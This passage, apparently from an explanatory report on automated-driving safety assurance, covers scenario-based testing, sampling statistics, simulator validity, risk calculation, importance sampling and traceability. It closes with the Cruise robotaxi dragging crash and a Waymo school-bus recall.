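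Physics sometimes justifies extending a result from a tested scenario to an untested one. If the car stops in time at 45 km/h with the pedestrian 20 m away, and it always reacts and brakes in the same way, it must also stop in time at 40 km/h from the same distance. The underlying assumption, which Neurohr and colleagues describe as smoothness, is that small changes in a parameter produce small changes in the outcome. They doubt that it holds for perception, because machine-learning systems can misclassify an image after a minor change to it.

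In the parked-vehicle example, suppose the car passes at 40 and at 45 km/h with its usual reaction time of 0.5 seconds. At 43 km/h, the pedestrian appears against a dark doorway in the decisive camera frames, and the software needs 1.1 seconds to recognise them. The car then needs about 23 m to stop and reaches the pedestrian's path at roughly 25 km/h. Both passing results were correct, but they did not rule out a failure at a speed between them.

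#### Parameters that hide failures

The doorway may not even be among the parameters the engineers vary. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested how much such omissions matter in the three scenario types of UN Regulation No. 157: a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead; a cut-out, where the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one; and a scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes.

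The study took recorded examples of each type from German motorways and simulated them twice, once with the other vehicles moving as recorded and once with their motion reduced to a few parameters. Because the recordings contained no near-collisions, it ran each one with ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. Four driver models took the place of the ADS. A good set of parameters should produce failures in the same cases as the recorded motion.

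One simplified cut-out scenario kept every vehicle at constant speed and had the vehicle ahead leave its lane instantly. It missed most of the failures of the two most cautious driver models, which had collided in only 21 and 23 of the 8,190 original simulations. A developer relying on the simplified version might have concluded that these models hardly ever fail. This suggests that the choice of parameters matters most for good systems, whose few remaining failures depend on details.

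The same instantaneous lane change had the opposite effect in cut-ins. It left the car less time to react and mostly produced failures that the recorded motion did not. For braking vehicles, a version close to the regulation's own used the initial speed, the final speed and the average deceleration, and generally missed many failures. A driver who brakes steadily can have the same average deceleration as one who brakes gently and then very hard, but the second is much more difficult to follow.

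Adding parameters makes it harder to estimate how common each combination is and to test enough of them, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. de Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require developers to justify their parameters, and that developers also simulate recorded scenarios without simplifying them. This seems a modest demand, given that the same system can pass or fail depending on the choice of parameters.

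#### How many passes are enough

Even with the right parameters, engineers have to choose which combinations of values to test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) compare two ways of choosing. One is to divide the range of every parameter into steps and test each combination, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten steps per parameter, four parameters require 10,000 tests and eight require 100 million.

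Testers can also choose starting conditions at random, in which case the calculation for miles without a fatal crash applies. To be 99% confident that no more than 0.1% of the starting conditions lead to failure, they need 4,603 runs without a failure, regardless of the number of parameters.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it limits the total share of failures but not where they lie. With four parameters, a region that spans almost 18% of each range contains about 0.1% of all combinations. In the parked-vehicle class, such a region could span about 5 km/h of speed, about 6 m of distance, and similar shares of the other two ranges. The car could fail every time in a region just under that size and the guarantee would still hold. If streets near schools often produce those values, the failures would be far more common on the road than in the tests.

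The calculation also requires independent random choices, and scenario generators do not always make them. Putze and colleagues had software generate 500 scenarios in which a cyclist crosses from behind three parked cars. One method, which forces each new scenario to differ from all earlier ones in at least one respect, produced long runs of near-identical scenarios and found its second large cluster only after almost 200 attempts. Restarting the software with a different random seed each time produced much more variety. If a driving system passed all 500 scenarios from the first method, the results might be evidence about only a handful of distinct situations.

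Even measuring the variety of scenarios is difficult. When Putze and colleagues averaged the distances between all pairs of scenarios, a method that produced many small clusters appeared far better than the others because its clusters lay far apart. Measures based on each scenario's nearest neighbour instead penalised the repetition within clusters.

Developers can also search for failures by steering each new test towards conditions that made the last one more dangerous. This finds some failures much faster than random sampling. But there may be several separate dangerous regions, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that a search can miss some of them. A search that finds no failures therefore does not give the percentage guarantee that random testing does.

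### How often the situations occur

We need to know how common each class of scenario is because some failures remain in practice. Even a perfect set of test results only shows that the failure rate in a class is below something like 0.1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the cars meet the class once a year or 50 times a day.

Representativeness measures how far a set of scenarios departs from those real frequencies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, express the mismatch in part with the total variation distance. If a fraction $s_k$ of the test scenarios and a fraction $d_k$ of real driving fall into category $k$, the distance is

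$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |s_k - d_k|$$

$D$ runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If half the tests take place at night but only 35% of the driving does, $D$ is 0.15.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the real fractions exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate them with Bayesian statistics. An analyst begins with a guess $y_k$ for each category and gives it a strength $n_0$, as though the guess rested on $n_0$ earlier observations. After $n$ recorded scenarios, of which $c_k$ fall into category $k$, the estimate becomes

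$$\frac{n_0 y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

Since the strength of the guess is arbitrary, they calculate the distance for a range of strengths and report an interval. A wide interval means that the conclusion depends heavily on the initial guess and that more recordings would help the developer.

Their invented example has 32 categories, which combine two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. The test set contains 1,600 scenarios and deliberately over-represents difficult conditions. Bad weather, for example, has 1.4 times its normal weight. The distance is still between 0.0011 and 0.0045, a mismatch of less than half a percent.

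That distance is too small to be informative. Drawing 1,600 scenarios at random from 32 equally common categories would produce a distance of about 0.05 by chance alone. The counts representing the real domain are probably the test set's own counts. In that case, the formula shrinks any difference between the test set and the initial guess by a factor of $(n_0 + 1{,}600)/n_0$, or 161 when the strength $n_0$ is 10, so a small result is guaranteed. The method could still be useful with separate data from the road. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets often share a source and list this as future work.

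They also compare only conditions that belong to both the ODD and the real domain. If a car is designed for dry roads and light rain, for example, they leave out snow that starts halfway through a trip. A developer could therefore get an excellent score without knowing how often the cars leave the conditions they were built for.

A large mismatch can be acceptable. Testing more bad weather than occurs is a sensible way to look for failures, and developers can correct for it when they calculate a risk figure if they know the real exposure to bad weather. Extra tests will not make up for not knowing that exposure.

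### From the simulator to the road

Most scenario tests take place in simulation, so the developer also has to show that the simulated car and its surroundings behave like real ones. Neurohr and colleagues explain that this depends on the validity of many separate models, such as those of sensors, weather and other road users, and on how the models interact. Each model could look accurate alone while the combination was wrong. In 2020, Neurohr and colleagues described validating simulators as an open research problem.

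A single inaccurate number can change test results substantially. The car in the parked-vehicle example brakes at 7 m/s² and can stop within 20 m from any speed up to 48.9 km/h. If it actually braked at only 5 m/s² because the street was wet, that limit would fall to about 42.7 km/h. The car would then pass about 757 tests instead of 965 in the earlier set of 1,000 speeds spread evenly between 20 and 50 km/h.

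The connection-loss study contains a larger example. With half braking and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, 37.4% of the start scenes ended in a collision under one model of the following driver and 82.6% under the other, although the recordings and the delay were the same. Brettin and colleagues note that researchers mainly use the intelligent driver model for traffic flow rather than rear-end collisions, and that the constant-braking model is too simple to represent a person fully. Neither percentage is reliable as a rate, but both models produce collisions, which is enough to support the conclusion about the hazard.

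Simulated failures are easier to verify than simulated passes. Engineers who see a simulated failure can rebuild that scenario on a test track and check whether the failure is real, but they cannot do the same for 100,000 simulated passes. Trusting a pass also requires a more complete simulator, because the simulator must be able to reproduce every mechanism that could have caused a failure. If it does not model low sun, no number of simulated tests will reveal a failure caused by low sun.

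Developers can check a simulator by running a sample of scenarios both in simulation and on a track. If the results agree in 50 scenarios, that is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in those 50. To trust it in other scenarios, developers have to assume that it stays accurate between the ones they checked, much as they have to assume that the car would pass the cases between those it has passed. A simulator that matches the track on dry asphalt at 40 km/h may still be inaccurate on a wet cobbled street.

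De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that more detailed simulators probably also need more parameters to describe each scenario. If a simulator includes rain, for instance, somebody has to decide how much rain to test and find out how often it falls.

### After the tests

All of this evidence concerns one version of the system in the domain as it was when the developer collected the data. If the software changes, engineers can at least run the same scenarios again. Changes in the domain are harder to handle because they may affect the scenarios themselves. Neurohr and colleagues therefore regard constant monitoring of the vehicles, and a process for updating the scenarios, as unavoidable.

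The Good-Turing figure of 0.12%, for example, holds only if future scenarios come from the same mixture as the recorded ones. A developer who recorded in winter may find many more cyclists in June. Opening the service in a second district also changes the mixture, and does so immediately. For a remotely driven car, moving to a street with poorer radio reception would change the risk even if the car and the traffic stayed the same, because the connection would fail more often.

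Continued recording can reveal some of these changes. If the share of scenarios that fit no existing class rises, the developer has reason to suspect that the domain has changed and can add new classes before relying on the old results.

Changes within a class are harder to notice. Pedestrians who learn that the cars always stop for them may start stepping out when the cars are closer. Every encounter would still belong to the known class of a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle, so the count of new classes would not rise. But the typical distance might fall from 20 m to 12 m, and the car needs more than 14 m to stop at 40 km/h.

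## Calculating the risk of a domain from scenario results

To calculate the risk of a domain, engineers need to know how often each scenario class occurs, called its exposure, and the probability that an encounter causes harm. For example, if pedestrians begin stepping out 12 m ahead of the car instead of 20 m, the risk across the district rises by an amount that depends on how often pedestrians step out. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to estimate both exposure and the probability of harm from recorded driving and simulation.

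The calculation starts with a single concrete scenario. Write $x$ for its parameter values, such as the car's speed and the distance to the pedestrian, and $h_i(x)$ for the probability that an encounter of class $i$ with those values ends in harm. This is the probability of a collision multiplied by the probability that such a collision injures somebody. Some values are much commoner than others, so the engineers average over the values that occur on the road:

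$$p_i = \int h_i(x)\, f_i(x)\, dx$$

Here $f_i(x)$ describes how common each combination of values is within the class. Suppose 98% of hidden pedestrians appear far enough ahead for the car to stop every time, while the other 2% appear so close that half of the encounters end in an injury. The average is $0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. If pedestrians become bolder and the share of close encounters rises to 4%, the average doubles to 0.02, even though the car is the same and meets no more pedestrians.

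Multiplying $p_i$ by the exposure $\lambda_i$, the number of encounters per hour, gives the expected number of harmful encounters per hour in that class. The risk of the domain is the sum over all $n$ classes, plus whatever harm comes from situations in no class:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, p_i + R_{\text{other}}$$

Expected numbers add up even when encounters come in clusters, so the sum does not require encounters to be independent of one another. That is fortunate. De Gelder and colleagues tested the common assumption that encounters arrive at random at a constant rate, and rejected it for all three classes they studied. (Clustering still matters for the uncertainty of the result, because ten cut-ins in one traffic jam are weaker evidence about the average rate than ten on different days.)

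Scenario classes can overlap. If a car cuts in and then brakes hard, the encounter may count in two classes, and the sum then includes its risk twice. Engineers can subtract the overlap if they can estimate it, or keep the sum as an upper limit on the risk.

Some hazards also last too long to count as encounters. A car may follow a lorry for twenty minutes and could wrongly accelerate at any moment. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by multiplying the share of driving time spent in the situation by the hourly rate of dangerous behaviour during it. The result is again a rate per hour, so it can be added to the same sum.

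Tests of the listed classes cannot measure $R_{\text{other}}$, because it covers only situations outside those classes. A million passes can reduce the estimates of $p_1$ to $p_n$ but leave $R_{\text{other}}$ unchanged. In the earlier Good-Turing example, the car met an unlisted situation about every 42 hours, or 24 times per 1,000 hours. Those 24 encounters might cause no injuries or, in the worst case, 24.

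Road driving includes the unlisted situations, so $T$ hours without harm show with 95% confidence that the total risk is at most about $3/T$ per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario testing, and finds none that can fully replace road testing.

### A rare class with most of the risk

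The following numbers are invented. "Harm" means an injury, and the classes do not overlap.

| Scenario class | Encounters per 1,000 hours | Probability of harm per encounter | Expected harm per 1,000 hours | Share of listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 26% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 20 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 21% |
| Hidden pedestrian steps out | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 53% |
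| All listed classes | 70.1 | | 0.0019 | 100% |

The car would injure somebody about once every 526,000 hours. Hidden pedestrians make up one encounter in 700 but account for about 53% of the listed risk, because each encounter is much more dangerous.

If the estimated exposure to hidden pedestrians is ten times too low, and the car really meets one per 1,000 hours instead of 0.1, the class contributes 0.01 and the total rises to 0.0109, nearly six times the original estimate. If the estimate is ten times too high, and the car meets only 0.01 per 1,000 hours, the total falls to 0.001, about half the original. Overestimating exposure can inflate the total by no more than the class's estimated contribution, but underestimating it can leave out many times that amount.

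The car's behaviour stayed the same in that calculation. Better testing would not have revealed the mistake, because the tests measure the probability of harm, and the figure of 0.01 was correct.

### Estimating exposure

For common scenario classes, engineers can count how often each one occurs in driving data. De Gelder and colleagues found 297 cut-ins in 63 hours of driving, or 4.71 per hour. Their software labels what each vehicle is doing, for example "changing lane" or "braking", and then searches for the combinations of labels that define a class.

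Counting encounters works badly for hidden pedestrians because they are so rare. At one encounter per 10,000 hours, a 63-hour recording would almost certainly contain none, which would show only that the rate is below about 48 per 1,000 hours, 480 times the rate in the example. Even 30,000 hours of recordings would contain only about three encounters. The usual 95% interval for that count runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.29 encounters per 1,000 hours, a 14-fold range.

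Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) used a much larger dataset in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*. It came from an American study in which more than 3,500 people drove about 34.5 million miles in cars fitted with cameras, radar and other sensors. The researchers' software found over 2.1 million turns at junctions, or about six per 100 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a dataset of that size covers about 1.4 million hours, enough for roughly 140 of the hidden-pedestrian encounters in the invented example. Researchers would still have to find those encounters, and a search for harsh braking would miss the ones in which the driver had already slowed down, which also count towards the exposure.

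Ali and colleagues combined this driving data with ten years of national crash records. For turns at junctions, the rates varied widely with severity. About 0.15 vehicles per 100 million miles were involved in a fatal crash, and 89 in a non-fatal crash known to the police. The recorded driving also included minor crashes that nobody had reported, and its rate was about 900 crashes per 100 million miles.

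Crash records alone are not enough to estimate exposure because they include only the encounters that ended badly. The rate of these encounters is the product of exposure and the probability of harm with a human driver. If junctions have few crashes with hidden pedestrians, pedestrians may rarely step out there, or human drivers may handle them well. An automated car would be fairly safe in the first case but might not be in the second.

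Exposure can also depend on the car. Betschinske and colleagues note that an automated system may influence the situations in which it operates. A car that leaves a long gap on the motorway makes it easier for other drivers to cut in, so it might meet twice as many cut-ins as the human drivers who supplied the data. Those cut-ins might also be gentler, in which case $\lambda_i$ and $f_i(x)$ would both be wrong, with opposite effects on the estimated risk.

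Dangerous conditions and dangerous encounters also tend to occur together. Suppose that hard-braking encounters are 50 times as risky on wet roads as on dry ones, and that roads are wet for 2% of driving time. If these encounters are equally common in all weather, wet roads roughly double their overall risk. But people may brake hard more often in the rain. If 6% of the encounters happen on wet roads, they almost quadruple it. Weighting the wet-road risk by the share of wet driving time would then underestimate the overall risk. De Gelder and colleagues say that the independence this shortcut assumes may be hard to justify.

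### What 300 passes show

Suppose the developer runs 300 hidden-pedestrian tests and the car injures nobody. The harm probability is then below about $3/300$, or 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles.

This holds only if the tests are independent and representative. In the example, all of the harm comes from the 2% of pedestrians who appear very close. If the engineers placed every pedestrian 20 m away, passing 300 tests, or even 300,000, would not show how the car handles pedestrians who appear very close.

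The value of 300 passes also varies greatly with exposure:

| Scenario class | Upper limit on harm per 1,000 hours after 300 passes | Passes needed to bound the harm probability at its value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 0.5 | 300,000 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0.2 | 150,000 |
| Hidden pedestrian steps out | 0.001 | 300 |

For hidden pedestrians, 300 passes are enough to put an upper bound of 0.001 injuries per 1,000 hours on the contribution to risk, because encounters are rare. For hard braking, the same number of passes cannot rule out a risk 1,000 times the true one. A developer who runs 300 tests in each class can therefore claim only that the listed risk is below about 0.7 injuries per 1,000 hours, although the true value is 0.0019.

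Even that claim has less than 95% confidence. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, and three such chances could add up to 15%. The exposure estimates can also be wrong. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, a developer who estimates a triggering event and the system's response to it separately adds the allowed chances of error for the two estimates. With three exposures and three harm probabilities, keeping 95% confidence overall means allowing each estimate a 0.83% chance of error. The developer then needs about 480 passes per class instead of 300. This number grows slowly as classes are added, to just under 800 per class for 67 classes.

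If the car hits a pedestrian in test 250, the developer cannot carry on and count the next 300 passes as though the longer series had been planned from the start, because extending a failed series gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under the ordinary statistical test the developer has to start again, probably after changing the system.

Werling and colleagues use a different estimate, which gives an expected value instead of an upper limit. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, they take the failure probability to be

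$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This follows from treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing. After 300 passes, the estimate is $1/302$, or 0.33%. Expected values can be added across classes without an error allowance for each, but the starting assumption makes the result depend on how the classes are divided. If the developer splits the class into pedestrians behind vans and pedestrians behind cars, with 150 of the passes in each, both estimates become $1/152$, or 0.66%, so the same evidence gives twice the estimated risk.

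### Importance sampling

Representative testing, which draws scenarios at the frequencies found on the road, wastes effort when harm is rare. In 1,000 hidden-pedestrian tests, about 20 pedestrians would appear very close and about ten encounters would cause an injury. With so few injuries, the estimated harm probability would typically be off by about 31% of its value.

Importance sampling means testing the rare dangerous cases more often and then counting each of them for less. Suppose that half of the 1,000 simulated pedestrians appear very close, instead of 2%. About 250 encounters now cause an injury. Dividing 250 by 1,000 would give a harm probability of 25%, which is far too high. Each close case was 25 times as common in the tests as on the road, so the engineers give it a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. The estimate becomes

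$$\frac{250 \times 0.04}{1{,}000} = 0.01$$

which is correct, and the typical error falls to about 5.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 33,000 runs to do as well.

If engineers draw parameter values from a distribution $g(x)$ instead of the real distribution $f(x)$, they weight each result by $f(x)/g(x)$. To choose $g$, De Gelder and colleagues simulated 10,000 ordinary scenarios and picked the 200 in which the vehicles came closest in time to colliding. They then drew new scenarios with parameter values close to those of the 200.

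The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of $f$. If 4% of pedestrians appear very close, the correct weight is 0.08 and the true harm probability is 0.02. An engineer who still assumes 2% gets 0.01, half the true value. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 narrows the error bar, but the estimate stays near 0.01.

That is a serious limitation because dangerous cases have the fewest recordings. De Gelder and colleagues estimated the distribution of cut-ins from 297 examples by replacing each recorded case with a small bell curve and adding up the curves. For very close cut-ins, which have few or no recordings, the weight depends heavily on the curves' width. Their reported uncertainties cover random variation between simulations but not the choice of width.

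The method gives the right answer on average only if $g$ is above zero wherever harm can occur. Bell curves meet this condition because they never quite reach zero, but a very small probability can be almost as misleading. For example, a fault might affect one real encounter in 1,000 and always cause an injury, but in conditions that the engineers' distribution produces only once in 100,000 runs. Although the estimate is still correct on average over many studies, a single study of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the fault altogether. If the fault does appear once, that injury has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated harm probability, when the fault's true contribution is 0.1 percentage points.

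Finding a good $g$ also becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. Betschinske and colleagues consider applying the same idea to road tests by choosing routes with more difficult situations and reweighting the results. They found no published example, and a route has so many relevant characteristics that the weights would be hard to determine.

### Risk estimates from recorded traffic

De Gelder and colleagues tried their method on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This longitudinal controller accelerates and brakes but does not steer, and a simulated human driver could take over, so it is well short of an ADS. The recordings came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove the same 50 km route of city streets, country roads and motorways six times.

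The study estimated how often each class would lead to a moderate or worse injury. The last column below gives the estimate if the human never intervenes. For braking and slower vehicles, this is the published exposure multiplied by the published injury probability without a driver. For cut-ins, the driver made almost no difference.

| Scenario class | Encounters per hour | Injuries per million hours, with driver as backup | Injuries per million hours, without backup |
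|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.72 | about 231 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.71 | 17.5 | about 18 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 0.000768 | about 98 |

With a driver as backup, cut-ins account for about 75% of the combined risk, even though braking is more than four times as common. Without a backup driver, the combined risk is roughly 15 times higher, and cut-ins account for about 5% of it. A developer who moved from driver assistance to an ADS and kept the old ranking of scenario classes would wrongly prioritise cut-ins.

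The tiny figure for slower vehicles is suspect because it implies that the driver prevents all but about one in 128,000 of the injuries that would otherwise occur. The simulated driver's reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 seconds, but the driver never looks at a phone for ten seconds. If a real driver failed to intervene in 1% of encounters, the risk would be about one injury per million hours, over 1,000 times the estimate. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the statistical uncertainty of the estimate is almost as large as the estimate itself.

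They also repeated the simulations with weak brakes that limited the car's deceleration to 3 m/s². The risk when the vehicle ahead brakes became about 50 times as high, while the risk from cut-ins stayed at the same order of magnitude. Poor visibility affected the risk only when the car approached a slower vehicle, because in the other dangerous encounters the vehicle ahead was already close enough to see. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, because some of the errors in exposure and in the simulator affect both conditions equally.

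All the exposures come from one route in daylight and good weather. De Gelder and colleagues say a developer would need extra arguments to use them for a substantially different ODD. They suggest starting a full assessment from an existing list of 67 scenario classes and expect a complex ODD to need more, so three classes are far too few to calculate the risk of a domain.

### Working backwards from a risk budget

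A developer can also use the formula in reverse, starting with an acceptable total and working out how reliable the car has to be in each class. Werling and colleagues describe how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their examples, which use numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, and the system has to cause fewer.

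One hazard is a tree falling onto the motorway just ahead of the car. The example assumes one reported case in Germany in ten years, which the engineers cautiously raise to one every five years. The tree endangers the car only if it lands in the gap behind the vehicle in front, which leaves about six dangerous falls per billion hours of driving. The engineers then assume that the car never reacts and always hits the tree. If one such collision in ten causes a severe injury, the risk is 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, or 0.4% of the figure for human drivers. Because exposure is so low, the engineers accept this risk without designing or testing any response to falling trees.

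In another example, the vehicle in front steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. In fleet data, this happens once every 50 hours, or 20 million times per billion hours. If the automated car did not react, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal, giving two million fatal crashes per billion hours. The engineers allow one fatal crash per billion hours, so the car may fail in at most one of every two million encounters.

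By the estimation method Werling and colleagues use, showing this directly would take about two million tests without a failure. They instead estimate the failure probability of each sensor and combine the results. Radar, camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) each detect obstacles separately, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Suppose the three sensors miss the obstacle zero, one and two times, respectively, in 1,000 staged encounters. Their estimated failure probabilities are then $1/1002$, $2/1002$ and $3/1002$. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail is about one in 91,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 91,000 tests without a failure.

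This saves a great deal of testing, but it relies heavily on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. If some condition made two sensors fail at once in one encounter out of 1,000, the car would fail about 90 times as often as the calculation suggests. Even 1,000 tests would have a more than one-in-three chance of never including that condition.

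The fuller model includes the car's speed, the position of the obstacle, the distance at which each sensor detects it and the likely injuries. It links these variables so that, for example, a difficult angle can affect several sensors at once. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 0.0056%. Multiplying this by the exposure gives about 1,120 such injuries per billion hours, more than seven times the figure for human drivers in all situations combined.

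So the design failed. In the simulations, most of the risk came from encounters at high speed, in which the sensors detected the obstacle late and the car needed longer to stop. The engineers saw in the fleet data that cars usually intrude into the lane when the neighbouring lane is congested, so they limited how much faster the automated car may drive than the traffic beside it. In the example, this brought the risk within the budget without lowering the top speed everywhere.

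Werling and colleagues let engineers move part of one scenario's budget to another during development, although an improved total can then conceal a worse result in one class. They also acknowledge that the developer may have overlooked a hazard, so they rely on monitoring the cars after launch and switching the system off on stretches of road where unexpected incidents accumulate.

### Where to spend the tests

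Engineers with a limited number of tests have to choose between spreading them over all the classes and drawing scenarios as they occur on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare the two. Their measure is the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario,

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \theta_i$$

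where $w_i$ is the share of real scenarios that belong to class $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the failure probability within it. This is the earlier sum expressed per scenario instead of per hour, with failure in place of harm and with classes that cover the whole ODD.

They assume that the car has a single fault, that engineers repair it perfectly if a test reveals it, and that both approaches use the same number of tests. Suppose the fault causes a failure in 1% of encounters in one class, and each approach runs 300 tests across the three invented classes. Scenario-based testing gives each class 100 tests. Mileage-based testing follows the real frequencies, so about 214 tests involve hard braking and usually none involves a hidden pedestrian.

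| Class that contains the fault | Chance that 100 tests in each class reveal it | Chance that 300 tests at road frequencies reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 63% | 88% |
| Hidden pedestrian steps out | 63% | 0.4% |

When tests are split equally among the $n$ classes, scenario-based testing does better than testing on random encounters if the faulty class makes up less than $1/n$ of real encounters, and worse if it makes up more. If the fault is spread evenly over all classes, scenario-based testing does better only if its chosen tests reveal the fault more often than random encounters would.

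Finding more faults does not necessarily make the car much safer, either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of these may reduce the risk less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. But in a vehicle, a rare failure may kill somebody, so a developer would have to weight failures by the harm they cause, as the risk formula does.

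The comparison also uses equal numbers of tests, even though scenario tests take far less time. On real roads, 300 encounters from the invented classes would take about 4,300 hours of driving, while a simulator could run 300 short scenarios very quickly. In practice the developer can run far more scenario tests, so their advantage is larger than the comparison suggests.

If those tests are run in simulation, the simulator's error affects the risk estimate. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented near-miss data. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83%. After improvements to the simulator, the simulated rate is 2.9% and the confidence reaches the 95% target. The developer then runs 50,000 simulations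 and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

That narrow interval applies to the car in the simulator. The check allowed the simulator result to differ by two percentage points from the road estimate, which came from only 500 scenarios. That tolerance may be acceptable for near misses, but it would be useless for the invented cut-ins, whose harm probability is 0.002%.

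## What traceability requires

Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links between a safety claim and the events, hazards, requirements and tests behind it. If a developer reports 0.0019 injuries per 1,000 hours, the total for the three invented classes, an assessor will need those links to find out which tests produced the 1% harm probability for hidden pedestrians and which requirement the car broke when it failed.

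*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a simple link that is usual in conventional software. An engineer numbers a requirement and types that number in a comment above the code that implements it. Writing the comment makes somebody think about why the code is there, though the comment proves nothing about the code. The links also help engineers find code without a requirement, which may add behaviour that nobody wanted, and requirements without code, which are often ones they forgot to implement.

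In vehicle safety, the word covers at least three different abilities:

- Hazard-to-test traceability leads forward from a hazard to the requirements, design and tests that address it.
- Figure-to-event traceability leads from a reported number back to the events that produced it.
- Failure-to-cause traceability leads from something that went wrong back to its cause in the system.

A project can have any of these without the others. Engineers might link the hidden-pedestrian hazard to a speed requirement, the planning software and 1,000 tests, but save only the pass rate of 96.5%. The hazard-to-test links are then complete, yet nobody can tell which 35 tests failed. Another developer might be able to trace a count of 20 collisions to 20 recordings but have no list of hazards. Those recordings might show what the car did but not why.

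### From a failure to its cause

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The robotaxi struck her, then dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws on an external investigation that Cruise commissioned, which included a technical root cause analysis.

According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software did not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after that impact. When it began the second manoeuvre, it no longer accounted for the car having just run over somebody. It also failed to detect her under the car, although her legs were partly visible on camera. Each of these causes needs a different repair. An investigation like this depends on recordings and access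 to the software, but it could succeed even if the company had never written down the hazard.

Engineers may identify only part of a failure's cause. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 robotaxis because they had driven past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes an update that stops the software from prioritising getting out of other vehicles' way over staying still for the bus. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but accident investigators at the NTSB are examining further incidents from January 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after it. A larger fleet or more attentive reporting might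 account for some of them. Still, either the update did not fully settle the conflict between the two priorities, or that conflict was only part of the cause.

### The parked vehicles, link by link

*Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (Nolte and Maurer, 2025) builds a hazard-to-test chain for the parked-vehicle scenario in SysML, a graphical language for describing a system as a set of connected diagrams. The paper adds its own element types, such as "pedestrian" in place of SysML's generic "block", so that traffic experts can read the diagrams without learning much SysML.

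The chain starts with the people the car might affect, in this case the general public. It leads to a use case, "Passing Parked Vehicles", which groups similar scenarios. For the scenario with the hidden pedestrian, one diagram shows everything the car has to deal with: the parked vehicles, the pedestrian, the lanes and their markings. Another diagram shows how the car must interact with them. Engineers then analyse the scenario for hazards and derive safety requirements.

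Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through the hazard analysis in a hypothetical case study. The hazard is injury to vulnerable road users, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with them. The analysis also reveals that the specification does not mention occluded areas, where a pedestrian might be but the car cannot see. The developer therefore has to add these areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be in them.

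Both examples stop before a test result. The last three rows below are invented and use the car's earlier stopping distances.

| Link | Parked-vehicle example | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| People to use case | The general public; passing parked vehicles | Whether the use cases leave out an affected group |
| Use case to scenario | A pedestrian hidden between two vehicles is about to step out | Whether the scenario contains everything the car must deal with |
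| Scenario to hazard | The car passes too fast and hits the pedestrian | Whether somebody analysed this scenario for possible harm |
| Hazard to requirement | Beside vehicles that can hide a person, the car must be able to stop within 20 m | Whether each hazard has a requirement, and each requirement a reason |
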